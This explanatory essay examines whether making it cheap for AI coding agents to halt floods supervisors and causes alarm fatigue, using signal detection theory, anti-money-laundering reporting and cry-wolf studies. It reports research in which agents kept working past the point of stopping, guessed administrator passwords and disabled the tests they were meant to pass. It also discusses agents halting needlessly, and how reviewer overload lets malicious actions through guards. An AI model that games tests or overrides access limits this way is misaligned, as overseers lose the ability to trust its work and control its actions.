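# Halt inflation and alarm fatigue when stopping becomes cheap

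## The worry that cheap halts will be ignored

A coding agent is an AI model that reads, writes and runs software on a person's behalf. Most such agents can stop partway through a task to ask that person a question, which takes the agent little effort. The person may get such questions all day. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) lists why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stops itself. In 35 percent of cases it offered the user a choice between approaches, in 21 percent it asked for diagnostic information or test results, in 13 percent it needed a vague request clarified, and in 12 percent it lacked a password or other access. An agent can't continue without a password it needs, but it could perhaps have chosen between two workable approaches itself. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

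A halt is a pause that a worker or an agent triggers itself, leaving the next decision to someone else, called the supervisor. A permission prompt, by contrast, is a request for approval that a rule in the software triggers before certain actions, regardless of the agent's own judgment. A developer often has to answer both. Permission prompts alone can require "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and users approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

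Hospital staff have a similar problem, called alarm fatigue, with monitors and software warnings. They respond slowly or not at all to signals after exposure to many that needed no action, though *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review of the research, notes that the field has no agreed definition of the term. The worry is that if AI agents can halt freely and easily, the people who supervise them will develop the same condition.

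### Three links

The worry is that making it easier to halt will lead to more halts, and that more halts will mean lower precision, the share of halts that were warranted. Supervisors would then respond less, because of either the lower precision or the number of halts. "Halt inflation" is growth in the number of halts that lowers precision. Each of these three causal claims could be false even if the other two are true.

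Making it easier to halt will lead to more halts only if difficulty was what prevented them. That is plausible for a factory worker who keeps a doubt to himself, but less obvious for an AI agent, which may have an easy way to stop and not use it. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a tool for handing a blocked task to a person. One of them, Qwen3-Coder-30B, used it in only a fifth of the runs where it could not have fixed the blockage itself.

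To conclude that more halts mean lower precision, we must also assume that the extra halts rest on weaker evidence than the old ones. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, the economist Előd Takáts models this formally for banks, which must report suspicious transactions to the authorities and face fines if they fail to. When the fines are excessive, banks report transactions that look less and less suspicious, and more reports can then carry less information. Making it easier to halt should work in much the same way, since it also makes speaking up more attractive relative to silence.

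But evidence from banking suggests that the assumption sometimes fails. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after on-site inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not confined to low-quality ones, so the banks had apparently been holding back some reports worth filing.

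Supervisors who can tell at a glance which halts matter have little reason to neglect the good ones, however many bad ones there are. Neglect becomes a problem when all halts look alike, or when answering them takes more time than supervisors have. Mondaq's *SAR quality over quantity*, an article on American suspicious activity reports, quotes an investigator named Horton on what this is like for the people who receive the reports: "If everything is important, then nothing is important."

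### Who pays for a halt

"Cheap" is ambiguous here because a halt burdens the one who halts, delays the work, and takes up the supervisor's attention.

Assembly line workers hesitate to stop the line largely for social reasons. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* describes what happens when a worker pulls the overhead rope: a lamp lights up with the station's number, a supervisor walks over, and the worker is associated with whatever happens next. A worker who keeps quiet avoids all this, and the defect turns up later, somewhere else. An AI agent has no reputation among coworkers to protect, and its tendency to keep going comes instead from how its developers trained and instructed it. Chen and colleagues suspect that training agents to complete tasks makes them keep trying when they should stop.

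A halt also delays the work that is waiting. A person who gets stuck can pick up another job, but *The Agent Board* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating agents, points out that a blocked agent has nothing else to do, so the surrounding software must make its waiting free. Mario Hayashi, a developer who gave his own agents a way to stop the line, writes in *The Factory Must Grow (Part III)* that an unnecessary stop takes "just five minutes and a re-dispatch". Any of his agents can write a halt notice to a file, and the program that hands out work then stops doing so until a person clears the notice. His agents did this several times in the first week, and at that rate five minutes matters little. A hundred halts a day at five minutes each would take more than eight hours of a supervisor's time.

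Because of that arithmetic, making it easier for an agent to halt need not reduce the attention each halt takes from the supervisor. An engineer can make halting effortless for the agent by adding one function to its tools, but the supervisor still has to read the message, recall the task, look at the code and decide. Saving the agent effort can even make more work for the supervisor, because a hastily written halt takes longer to understand. Chen and colleagues had an AI judge rate the tickets that agents filed when they gave up a task. It found that nearly all the tickets named the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7 percent only partly described the agent's progress. Whoever takes over such a task has to reconstruct what the agent had already done.

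Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, compares two guards, which are programs that decide which of an agent's actions must go to a human reviewer. One guard sends five actions a day and the other sends five hundred. In Turan's example, the busier guard is less safe, though most people would call it safer, because routine requests use up the limited attention the reviewer needs for dangerous ones. Turan argues that by the three-hundredth routine approval, the reviewer is tired and in the habit of clicking yes, so a malicious action deep in the pile gets through, while a reviewer with five requests reads each one carefully.

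### Counting halts

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and 20 of them contain a real problem. The base rate, the share of all steps with a real problem, is 2 percent. A hit is a halt at one of those 20 steps. A miss is a problem step where the agent carries on. A false halt is a halt where nothing needed the supervisor. Precision is hits divided by all halts.

| Situation | Hits | Misses | False halts | All halts | Precision |
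|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting is costly | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Halting is cheap; the extra halts rest on weaker evidence | 18 | 2 | 147 | 165 | 11% |
| Halting is cheap; many extra halts are problems once kept quiet | 18 | 2 | 18 | 36 | 50% |

When halting is burdensome, the agent leaves half the problems unreported. When halting becomes easy and the agent stops on weaker evidence, it catches eight more problems but adds 137 false halts, about 17 for each extra problem. In signal detection terms, its threshold is lower, but it is no worse at telling problems from harmless oddities. Low precision therefore doesn't prove that the detector is bad, since rare problems are enough to cause it. If only ten of the 1,000 steps had a problem, the same threshold would give nine hits and about 149 false halts, and precision would fall below 6 percent.

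The bottom row is the hopeful case, in which the number of halts rises by 80% and precision stays the same. It fits a workforce that already knew about problems but had not been reporting them.

The table also shows how much less responsive supervisors must become before cheap halting does harm. Suppose a supervisor who gets only 20 halts handles them all properly and so catches ten problems. If the same person gets 165 halts, 18 of them real, they can overlook seven of the 18 and still catch more problems than before. Cheap halting catches fewer problems only if the supervisor handles fewer than ten of the 18 properly, or about 56 percent. This leaves out the time spent on false halts, which may be reason enough to object. The worry about ignored halts is therefore justified only if people respond a good deal less when halts become more frequent.

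Turan's simulation has a reviewer who does slip that far. It assumes the reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews and steadily less reliable after that. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57 percent of dangerous actions got past both the guard and the reviewer when the guard escalated everything, compared with 42 percent when it escalated about two thirds of actions. Turan notes that the decline is an assumption, so the result shows that more oversight can reduce safety, but not whether it does with real people.

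### Disbelief and overload

A supervisor can fail to respond to a halt because of disbelief or overload. Someone who has answered forty halts and found nothing in thirty-eight of them learns that the next is probably nothing too, and may dismiss it without checking even when there is time to check. An overloaded supervisor may believe every halt and still leave some unanswered because there are too many to get through.

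Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described both. One said of a familiar medication alert, "I just know that this is not relevant to me." Others were worn down by the time and effort needed to interpret alerts and respond properly.

Halts can overload a supervisor even when none of them are false. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, models halts as a queue in which they arrive at random and wait for a free operator. A supervisor who needs five minutes per halt on average can answer twelve an hour. Under the standard formula for such a queue, if six halts arrive an hour, each waits an average of five minutes before the supervisor gets to it. At eleven an hour the average wait is 55 minutes, and at twelve it grows without limit. If people can undo the agent's action only within the first ten minutes, an answer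 can come too late well before halts reach that rate.

Overload and disbelief need different remedies. A second supervisor would shorten the queue but wouldn't restore trust in halts that are nearly always false. Raising precision helps with disbelief, but it relieves overload only to the extent that it reduces the total number of halts. The two problems are hard to tell apart from the outside. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who turn approval off because the alternative is hundreds of prompts per session. They may have concluded that the prompts are worthless, or they may want to get some work done.

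In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York to try to distinguish cognitive overload from desensitization. Overload means having too much information to sort in the time available, while desensitization means responding less as the same alert recurs. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians became 30 percent less likely to accept any given reminder. Seeing more patients made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. This pattern suggests overload within the visit. However, acceptance also fell by 10 percent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The researchers regard repeats as close to false alarms, so this result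 points towards disbelief. Their categories do not exactly match the two failures, and records of clicks cannot show what a clinician was thinking.

### When halting is expensive

In Toyota's andon system, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord or presses a button, and a team leader comes to help. The line stops only if they cannot fix the problem in time. Lean practitioners have proposed the thinking behind andon as a model for AI agents because it stops abnormal work early, brings in a person and turns each stop into a lesson (e.g. Bernhard, Olivencia and Reke, 2026, *When AI goes rogue, and what Jidoka teaches us*).

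Toyota's cord is also the best-known case of people halting very often. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) retells a 2007 BBC story in which workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week. Workers at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, with similar equipment, pulled it twice a week. The comparison is rough because it comes from one news story and doesn't adjust for the size of the plants, but Ford probably had more than a thousandth of Toyota's problems. The BBC attributed the gap to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. A supervisor at Dearborn would have had no alarm fatigue, but would also have known very little about what was going wrong on the line.

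Agents can also fail by continuing when they should stop. Anthropic says it aims to train Claude to balance pausing too often against pausing too rarely, since an agent that never pauses risks misreading what the user wanted. Chen and colleagues tested how long agents continue by putting obstacles, such as a source folder the agent had no right to change, into software repair tasks that agents could otherwise solve. When only outside help could clear the obstacle, agents had gathered enough evidence to know this in 98.6 percent of runs, on average by about the eighth step. They then made 39 more tool calls on average, and in 34 percent of runs they continued until their budget of 80 steps ran out. They had no dedicated tool for calling a person, but stopping was already easy because they could submit the work as unverified at any time. Some instead guessed administrator passwords or disabled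 the tests they were supposed to pass, and every such attempt that the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

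## How the cost of a halt sets how often halts come

An AI agent that finds something odd in a file must decide whether it is odd enough to stop for. A more cautious agent makes more false halts but misses fewer real problems. Signal detection theory is the standard mathematics for such decisions, and it gives a precise version of the claim that agents halt more often when halting is less disruptive.

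### Two curves and a threshold

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the idea with an observer looking down a street on a foggy night. Footsteps, a trace of perfume and a vague outline all suggest that someone is coming, and the observer combines them into a single number, the strength of the evidence. The number tends to be higher when someone is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next, so an empty street sometimes seems occupied.

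A coding agent's evidence might be a failing test, a missing file or an instruction that doesn't fit the code. Across many steps, the strength of the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, one for harmless steps and one further to the right for steps with a real problem. In the simplest version of the theory, both curves have the same width. Discriminability, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. Given two steps, one of which has a problem, an agent with a d′ of 2 would identify the problem step 92 percent of the time, and an agent with a d′ of 3 would identify it 98 percent of the time.

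The threshold is the point on the evidence scale above which the halter stops. A lower threshold produces more warranted halts and more false ones, but does not change d′.

A halter that stops incurs the cost of a false halt if the step was harmless, while one that continues incurs the cost of a miss if there was a problem (strictly, the difference in cost between missing the problem and catching it). To minimize its expected loss, it should stop when the chance of a problem times the cost of a miss is greater than the chance of no problem times the cost of a false halt. If a miss costs 100 and a false halt costs 10, the threshold is a 10/110, or about 9 percent, chance of a problem. If a false halt costs only 1, the threshold falls to 1/101, or about 1 percent.

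To get from evidence to a chance, the halter needs the base rate, p, and the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a given strength of evidence is on problem steps than on harmless ones. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood ratio by p/(1 − p), the odds of a problem before looking at the evidence. The halter should therefore stop when the likelihood ratio exceeds this value:

optimal ratio = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false halt ÷ cost of a miss)

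With two bell curves of equal width, that ratio corresponds to a single point on the evidence scale, which starts from zero at the average harmless step and counts in standard deviations:

threshold = ln(optimal ratio)/d′ + d′/2

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the optimal ratio is 1, the first term is zero and the threshold lies halfway between the peaks, where the curves cross. The threshold is higher when problems are rare and lower when misses are more harmful. Landy points out that airport baggage screeners and radiologists face both conditions, because bombs and tumors are rare but missing one can be disastrous.

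### What a tenfold cut does

At a base rate of 2 percent, 20 of 1,000 steps contain a problem and 980 do not. Suppose the halter has a d′ of 2 and a miss costs 100. If a false halt costs 10, the optimal ratio is 49 × 10/100, or 4.9, which puts the threshold at 1.79. The halter then stops on about 3.6 percent of the harmless steps and 58 percent of the problem steps. If the cost of a false halt falls to 1, the optimal ratio falls to 0.49 and the threshold to 0.64, and the halter stops on 26 percent of the harmless steps and 91 percent of the problem steps.

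| d′ | Cost of a false halt | Threshold | Halts | Problems caught (of 20) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1.79 | 47 | 11.6 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.64 | 273 | 18.3 | 7% |
| 3 | 10 | 2.03 | 37 | 16.7 | 45% |
| 3 | 1 | 1.26 | 121 | 19.2 | 16% |

With a d′ of 2, cutting the penalty for a false halt to a tenth produces almost six times as many halts. An optimal ratio below 1 means that the halter stops even at some steps where the evidence mildly suggests that all is well. It does so because any step has a 2 percent chance of a problem before the halter looks at it, and with the lower penalty a 1 percent chance is enough reason to stop.

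If the cost of a false halt really has fallen to 1, the halter is right to make more of them. It makes 219 more false halts and catches 6.6 more problems, so it spends about 33 units of cost to avoid each loss of 100. Total losses from misses and false halts fall from 873 per 1,000 steps at the old threshold to 430 at the new one. A well-adjusted halter can therefore have a precision of only 7 percent. Even when false halts cost 10 and the halter decides perfectly, three quarters of its halts are false.

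Lowering the threshold always lowers precision in this model, because each newly included step has weaker evidence behind it than every step already included. So as long as only the threshold changes, the second link in the worry about easier halts, that more halts lead to lower precision, needs no separate assumption. If halts increase and precision doesn't fall, something else must also have changed, such as how closely the halter looks.

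People probably respond less to a change in cost than the formula predicts. Landy describes a common experimental finding that when problems are rare or one kind of mistake is worse than the other, people move their threshold away from the halfway point in the right direction, but not far enough. Suppose a worker with a d′ of 2 moves the threshold only half as far as the formula recommends. The tenfold cut then raises the worker's halts from about 94 to about 219 per 1,000 steps, a little more than double. The increase is this small partly because the worker was already halting too often before the cut.

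Better discriminability also reduces the effect of a cut in the cost of halting. A tenfold cut moves the threshold by ln(10)/d′, which is 1.15 standard deviations with a d′ of 2 but only 0.77 with a d′ of 3. After the cut, a halter with a d′ of 3 makes about three times as many halts as before, compared with six times for a halter with a d′ of 2. It also catches more problems than the other halter both before and after the cut. After the cut, precision is 16 percent with a d′ of 3 and 7 percent with a d′ of 2.

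### When the supervisor pays

So far this section has treated the loss from a false halt as a single number. In practice, the loss may have fallen only for the halter. Suppose the halter used to lose 10 from a false halt, counting everyone's time, and a new tool cuts the halter's own share to 1 while the supervisor still loses 9. A halter that considers only its own share will set the threshold at 0.64, as if the whole loss had fallen to 1.

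At the full cost of 10, losses are now 2,723 per 1,000 steps, compared with 1,194 at the higher threshold. Never halting would miss all 20 problems and lose 2,000. In this example, halting based on the halter's private cost is therefore worse than never halting, even though it catches more than nine in ten problems. The halter is no worse at spotting problems than before, and it correctly minimizes losses for the cost it faces.

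Economists call such a burden an externality, meaning that it falls on someone other than the person whose decision causes it. In the textbook example, a factory that pays nothing for its air pollution will pollute too much. The halter likewise gives up nothing to use the supervisor's attention, and so uses too much of it.

Precision falls from 25 to 7 percent whether the full cost of a halt has dropped or only the halter's share of it. Both cases are halt inflation, meaning more halts and lower precision, but the inflation is a mistake only in the second. Because precision falls equally in both, telling them apart also requires knowing what an interruption costs the supervisor and whether the halter takes that into account.

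The example assumes that every false halt costs the supervisor 9 units, however many false halts there are. If supervisors start to neglect halts once most of them are false, each false halt also makes the warranted ones less useful, and the true cost is higher still.

### Takáts's banks

Takáts built his model of banks around that kind of loss. The American government fines banks for failing to report money laundering that comes to light later, but not for reporting innocent customers. One bank falsely reported Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader.

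The model follows a single transaction:

1. The transaction is either legitimate or money laundering, and laundering is the less likely of the two.
2. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction. If it does, it gets a signal, high or low, that is usually but not always right.
3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs it something.
4. The government sees only whether there is a report, and not how suspicious the bank was. It then chooses how hard to investigate.
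5. If an investigation uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, the bank pays a fine.

If the fine is very low, the bank doesn't monitor, to save money. If the fine is in a middle range, the bank monitors and reports only transactions with a high signal, which is the best outcome. If the fine is too high, the bank reports everything. The government then can't tell from the reports which transactions to investigate, so the chance of a successful prosecution drops back to where it would be with no reports. Takáts calls this rise and fall an "Information Laffer curve," after the curve in which tax revenue rises and then falls as the tax rate increases. When fines are too high, society is worse off than with no fines, because banks pay to monitor and file for no benefit.

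Invented numbers can show where the limits of the middle range come from. Suppose one transaction in ten is laundering and the bank's signal is right 90 percent of the time. Monitoring a transaction costs $200, filing a report costs $100, and the government uncovers 2 percent of laundering among unreported transactions. A transaction with a low signal still has a 1.2 percent chance of being laundering, so a bank that doesn't report it has about one chance in 4,100 of a fine. Reporting it anyway is worthwhile once the fine exceeds $410,000. Monitoring every transaction and reporting the suspicious ones costs the bank an average of $218 per transaction and reduces its chance of a fine by 0.18 percentage points, which is worthwhile only if the fine is above about $121,000. If the fine is between these two figures, the bank monitors every transaction but reports only the suspicious ones.

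If new software cuts the cost of filing to $10, the bank will report everything once the fine exceeds $41,000, but it will still monitor only if the fine is at least about $112,000, so no fine can make it monitor without also making it report everything. Takáts proves that, in general, the best outcome is possible only if reporting is expensive enough compared with monitoring, and he warns that new technology could cause excessive reporting by making reports cheaper.

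Cheap reporting alone would not cause the excess, because a bank in the model files no reports when there is no fine for silence. The excess comes from combining that fine with cheap reporting. The halting threshold likewise depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so it is the same whether a false halt costs 10 and a miss 1,000, or a false halt costs 1 and a miss 100. A manager who punishes workers heavily for every missed defect can therefore cause as many false halts as one who makes halting effortless. The same should hold for a developer who trains an agent with a large penalty for missed problems and a small one for needless questions.

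It is uncertain how well this model describes real banks. For the United States, Takáts shows that fines by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury agency that collects the reports, grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The yearly number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and by about 45,000 a year afterward. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports whether or not the conduct was suspicious. This fits the model, but a few years of national totals can't rule out other explanations, especially for a period that includes the September 11 attacks and a major change in the law.

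Evidence from Europe is mixed. Regulators there and in the United States switched from fixed reporting rules to a system that relies on banks' own judgment of risk, hoping to reduce needless reports. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that reports became more numerous and less informative in most countries because firms feared sanctions for not reporting. The Netherlands was an exception. In *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) modeled Italian reporting with two bell curves and a threshold, and concluded from data for 2009 to 2012 that false reports had probably increased while missed cases fell. They inferred the fall from their model because they could not observe missed cases directly.

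Gara and colleagues found that reporting in the same country rose after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This seems to conflict with the previous result, but that study covered the whole industry under new rules, while Gara and colleagues studied banks that had just been inspected. The effect of inspections was clearest where the authority followed up with some kind of intervention. Inspectors may push a bank to monitor its customers more closely, which raises d′, as well as to report weaker suspicions.

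The number of suspicious activity reports has kept growing, from 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022 to 4.8 million in 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Investigators still use them. Of the criminal investigations that the US tax authority opened in 2025, 11.7 percent began with a report filed under the Bank Secrecy Act, and nearly nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report. But in 88.6 percent of the cases it opened, the main subject already had at least one filing under the Act, which may be a routine record of a large cash transaction. So investigators seem to search the filings for an existing case more often than they open a case because of one. A weak report can sit on file, doing little harm, until somebody needs it. A halt based on equally weak evidence holds up work until a supervisor answers it, so excessive halting may do more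 harm than excessive filing.

An agent that halts can also explain what it found and how sure it is, whereas the bank in the model can only report or stay silent. If those explanations are reliable and quick to read, people can still pick out the strong halts among many weak ones.

### Charging a fee

Takáts suggests that the government could lower the fines, or exempt banks with a good reporting record from them for a period. It could also charge banks a fee for every report. Each report makes all the others a little less informative, and the bank that files it ignores this harm because it falls on the users of the reports. A fee would make the bank take it into account. The money could go back to the industry as a whole, since the fee is meant to change each bank's decision and not to raise revenue.

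Lower fines have moved closer to official policy. *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes a 2026 proposal to concentrate enforcement on banks that fail to set up an effective program. Banks that have set one up would face major action only for a "significant or systemic failure" to maintain it. The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in July 2026 that would not focus on "isolated, technical, or immaterial" deficiencies, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Neither proposal, as described, includes a charge for reports.

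The equivalent for halts would be a fee equal to the supervisor's cost. The fee need not be money. A developer could subtract a small amount from an agent's training reward for each halt, or limit a team's halts per week. In the 1,000-step example, a fee of 9 on each false halt brings the halter's cost back to 10 and its threshold back to 1.79.

Under the formula, a fee on false halts also deters warranted ones. The halter doesn't know which halts are false when it makes them, so it can avoid the fee only by raising the single evidence threshold it uses for all steps. The fee removes 219 false halts per 1,000 steps, but problems caught drop from 18.3 to 11.6.

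A fee on every halt, as in Takáts's proposal for reports, deters slightly more than a charge on false halts alone. The halter pays 9 even when it is right, so a false halt costs it 10 and catching a problem saves it only 91. The optimal ratio becomes 49 × 10/91, or about 5.4, and the threshold rises to 1.84. The halter makes about 43 halts and catches 11.3 problems. The narrower charge, however, requires someone to judge afterward whether each halt was justified on the evidence available at the time. Takáts assumes that nobody can do this for banks. Such judgments may be easier for software agents, which usually leave a record of what they read and did.

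Whether the fee does more good than harm depends on the cost of a miss. If a false halt costs 10 in full and a miss costs 100, the fee is clearly worthwhile, because the 219 false halts it prevents would have cost about 2,190 and the 6.6 additional misses cost about 660. But if a miss really costs 1,000, and both the halter and whoever set the fee wrongly believe it costs 100, the additional misses cost about 6,600 and the fee does far more harm than good. The break-even point is a miss cost of about 330, so the fee is safe here only if the true cost of a miss is at most about three times the estimate. That accuracy seems achievable for a misplaced comma, but estimates are probably much less reliable for a deleted database or a security hole.

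A fee that is too high has the same defect. If the fee raises the cost of a false halt to 50 when the true cost is 10, the halter makes only about ten halts per 1,000 steps and catches between five and six of the 20 problems. Precision rises to 55 percent, which would look like an improvement to anyone who tracked only precision.

Besides moving the threshold, a fee makes careful checking more valuable to the halter. Without a fee, raising d′ from 2 to 3 reduces the halter's own losses by 246 units per 1,000 steps. When the halter bears the full loss of 10 units per false halt, the same improvement saves it 654. The fee has this benefit only if the halter also bears the losses from misses, since otherwise it could avoid the fee by not looking for problems.

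Raising d′ is also the one change that reduces false halts without giving up warranted ones. If each false halt counts as its full loss of 10, a halter with a d′ of 3 and no fee loses 1,096 per 1,000 steps, slightly less than the 1,194 lost by a halter with a d′ of 2 and exactly the right fee. But it halts 121 times rather than 47, so its supervisor is much busier. A halter with both the higher d′ and the fee halts 37 times, catches 16.7 problems and loses 540. An agent may be able to raise its d′ by reading one more file or running one more test before it stops, which takes computing time but none of the supervisor's time.

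## What supervisors do when most signals are false

In the worked example so far, supervisors deal properly with every halt. But once halting became easy for the halter with a d′ of 2, only about 7 percent of its halts were warranted, and a supervisor who notices this may stop taking them seriously. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Much of what they know about it comes from experiments in which students handle an unreliable alarm and another task at the same time.

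In *Cry Wolf* (1984), Breznitz describes an early series of such experiments. He threatened volunteers with electric shocks and studied how false alarms changed their fear and their efforts to protect themselves. In one experiment, volunteers received three successive warnings during the three minutes before the shock and could act to protect themselves at any point. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz suspected that the relationship between fear and protective action depended mainly on when people made this decision, so he varied the timing in his next experiment. People who decide this early probably rely on what they already think of the warning. If so, earlier false alarms do their harm before anyone investigates the new one.

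### Why accurate alarms are mostly false

Most halts in the worked example are false largely because problems are rare. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) likewise argue that even with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate, only a small proportion of warnings will precede a real collision, because collisions are so rare.

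Suppose such a device detects 99 percent of impending collisions and also gives a warning in 1 percent of safe situations. If one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, 100,000 situations include 100 dangerous ones, which produce 99 correct warnings. The other 99,900 are safe and produce 999 false warnings, so about 9 percent of all warnings are true. If only one situation in 10,000 is dangerous, the figure drops to about 1 percent, even though the device's detection and false-warning rates are unchanged.

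A careful driver gets into fewer dangerous situations than a reckless driver, so the same alarm will be less trustworthy for the careful driver. The problem persists when designers make the alarm harder to trigger. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) notes that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings.

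### Answering some alarms and ignoring others

Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, interrupted 138 students with alarms during a demanding computer task. The alarms varied in urgency, and 25, 50 or 75 percent of them were true. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, the published article on the experiment, reports that students saw green, yellow or red signals and heard warning sounds from civilian aircraft cockpits. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly three quarters of the alarms when three quarters were true. The other 10 percent answered either all of the alarms or none. Urgency and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

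Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75 percent of alarms are true and a student answers 75 percent of them at random, the student makes the right choice 62.5 percent of the time. Answering every alarm would be right 75 percent of the time. If only 25 percent of alarms are true, matching is still right 62.5 percent of the time, while ignoring every alarm is right 75 percent of the time. This comparison assumes that missing a true alarm is as bad as answering a false one.

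People do not always match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant control room. About six containers came past each minute, and a green or red light showed whether an alarm system judged the contents to be sound. Participants had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass, while also doing mental arithmetic to order chemicals. They gained two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one.

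All five groups used the same alarm system, which caught 80 percent of bad containers and gave a false alarm for 40 percent of good ones, a d′ of about 1.1. The researchers changed only the base rate of bad containers, which gave the groups alarms with a precision of 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent.

In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. By the second block of trials, students whose alarms had a precision of 10 percent answered about 16 percent of them, while those in the 70 and 90 percent groups answered nearly all. Of the 35 students whose alarms had a precision of 50 percent or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered practically every alarm. Ignoring alarms left more time for the arithmetic, and the groups with low precision completed more of it.

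Other experiments also disagree on how fully people adjust. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer found that students in a simulated production task adjusted only partly and were still responding to worthless warnings at the end. In *Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task* (2001), participants learned to ignore cues of low validity and relied only on highly valid ones. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, Getty and colleagues found that responses were mostly quick when at least 39 percent of warnings were true and clearly slower at 25 percent. There is probably no single level of precision at which people stop responding to an alarm.

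### When people can check

A supervisor who receives a halt from an AI agent can usually look at the code or the error message before deciding what to do. Similarly, the students in the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues could open a menu and inspect a heat image of the container, which always gave the right answer. The check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do the arithmetic.

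The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Checking was the most common response to alarms at every level of precision up to 70 percent, and none of the 80 participants ignored more than nine in ten alarms. Participants made the right decision on 98 percent of alarms when precision was 10 percent, but on only 82 percent when it was 70 percent, because they more often accepted the alarm without checking. They seem to have worried more about missing a bad container than about reworking a good one, although the scoring weighted both errors equally.

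The frequent checking reduced participants' output on the other task. In the three groups with the lowest precision, they completed about 61 chemical orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds in a third experiment reduced checking only slightly.

The fourth experiment added another task, in which participants had to exchange coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. People in the 10 percent group again ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than nine in ten. At a precision of 30 percent, people still checked most of the time. Low precision therefore led people to neglect alarms they could check only when they also had a heavy workload. That combination is the concern with agents, because a developer who supervises several of them is likely to be busy, and understanding a halt takes much longer than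 eight seconds.

### Trusting silence

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes compliance, which is how readily people act when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is how much they trust that silence means safety. Someone who relies fully on a smoke detector doesn't get up at night to check for smoke. In theory, compliance should depend on how many alarms are false, and reliance on how many dangers the alarm misses.

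If people behaved this way, easier halting would let a supervisor safely pay less attention to the agent between halts, because fewer of the steps without a halt would contain a problem. This would make up for some of the extra interruptions. In the 1,000-step example, when a halter with a d′ of 2 makes 47 halts, about 0.9 percent of the other 953 steps contain a problem. When the same halter makes 273 halts, only about 0.2 percent of the remaining steps do.

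Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms leave reliance intact. They had 32 students keep a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. In half of the trials the gauge left its safe range (a failure), and the student had to press a key. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

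| Alarm | Time to respond to a failure | Time when the alarm was correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Many misses | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

Students whose alarm often missed failures still responded at once when it sounded, so misses did not hurt compliance. Students whose alarm often sounded falsely took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with a perfect alarm. They agreed with 93 percent of the true alarms, apparently after checking the gauge, but they also accepted 35 percent of the false ones. Although their alarm caught every failure, they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no alarm (d′ of 2.04 versus 3.03).

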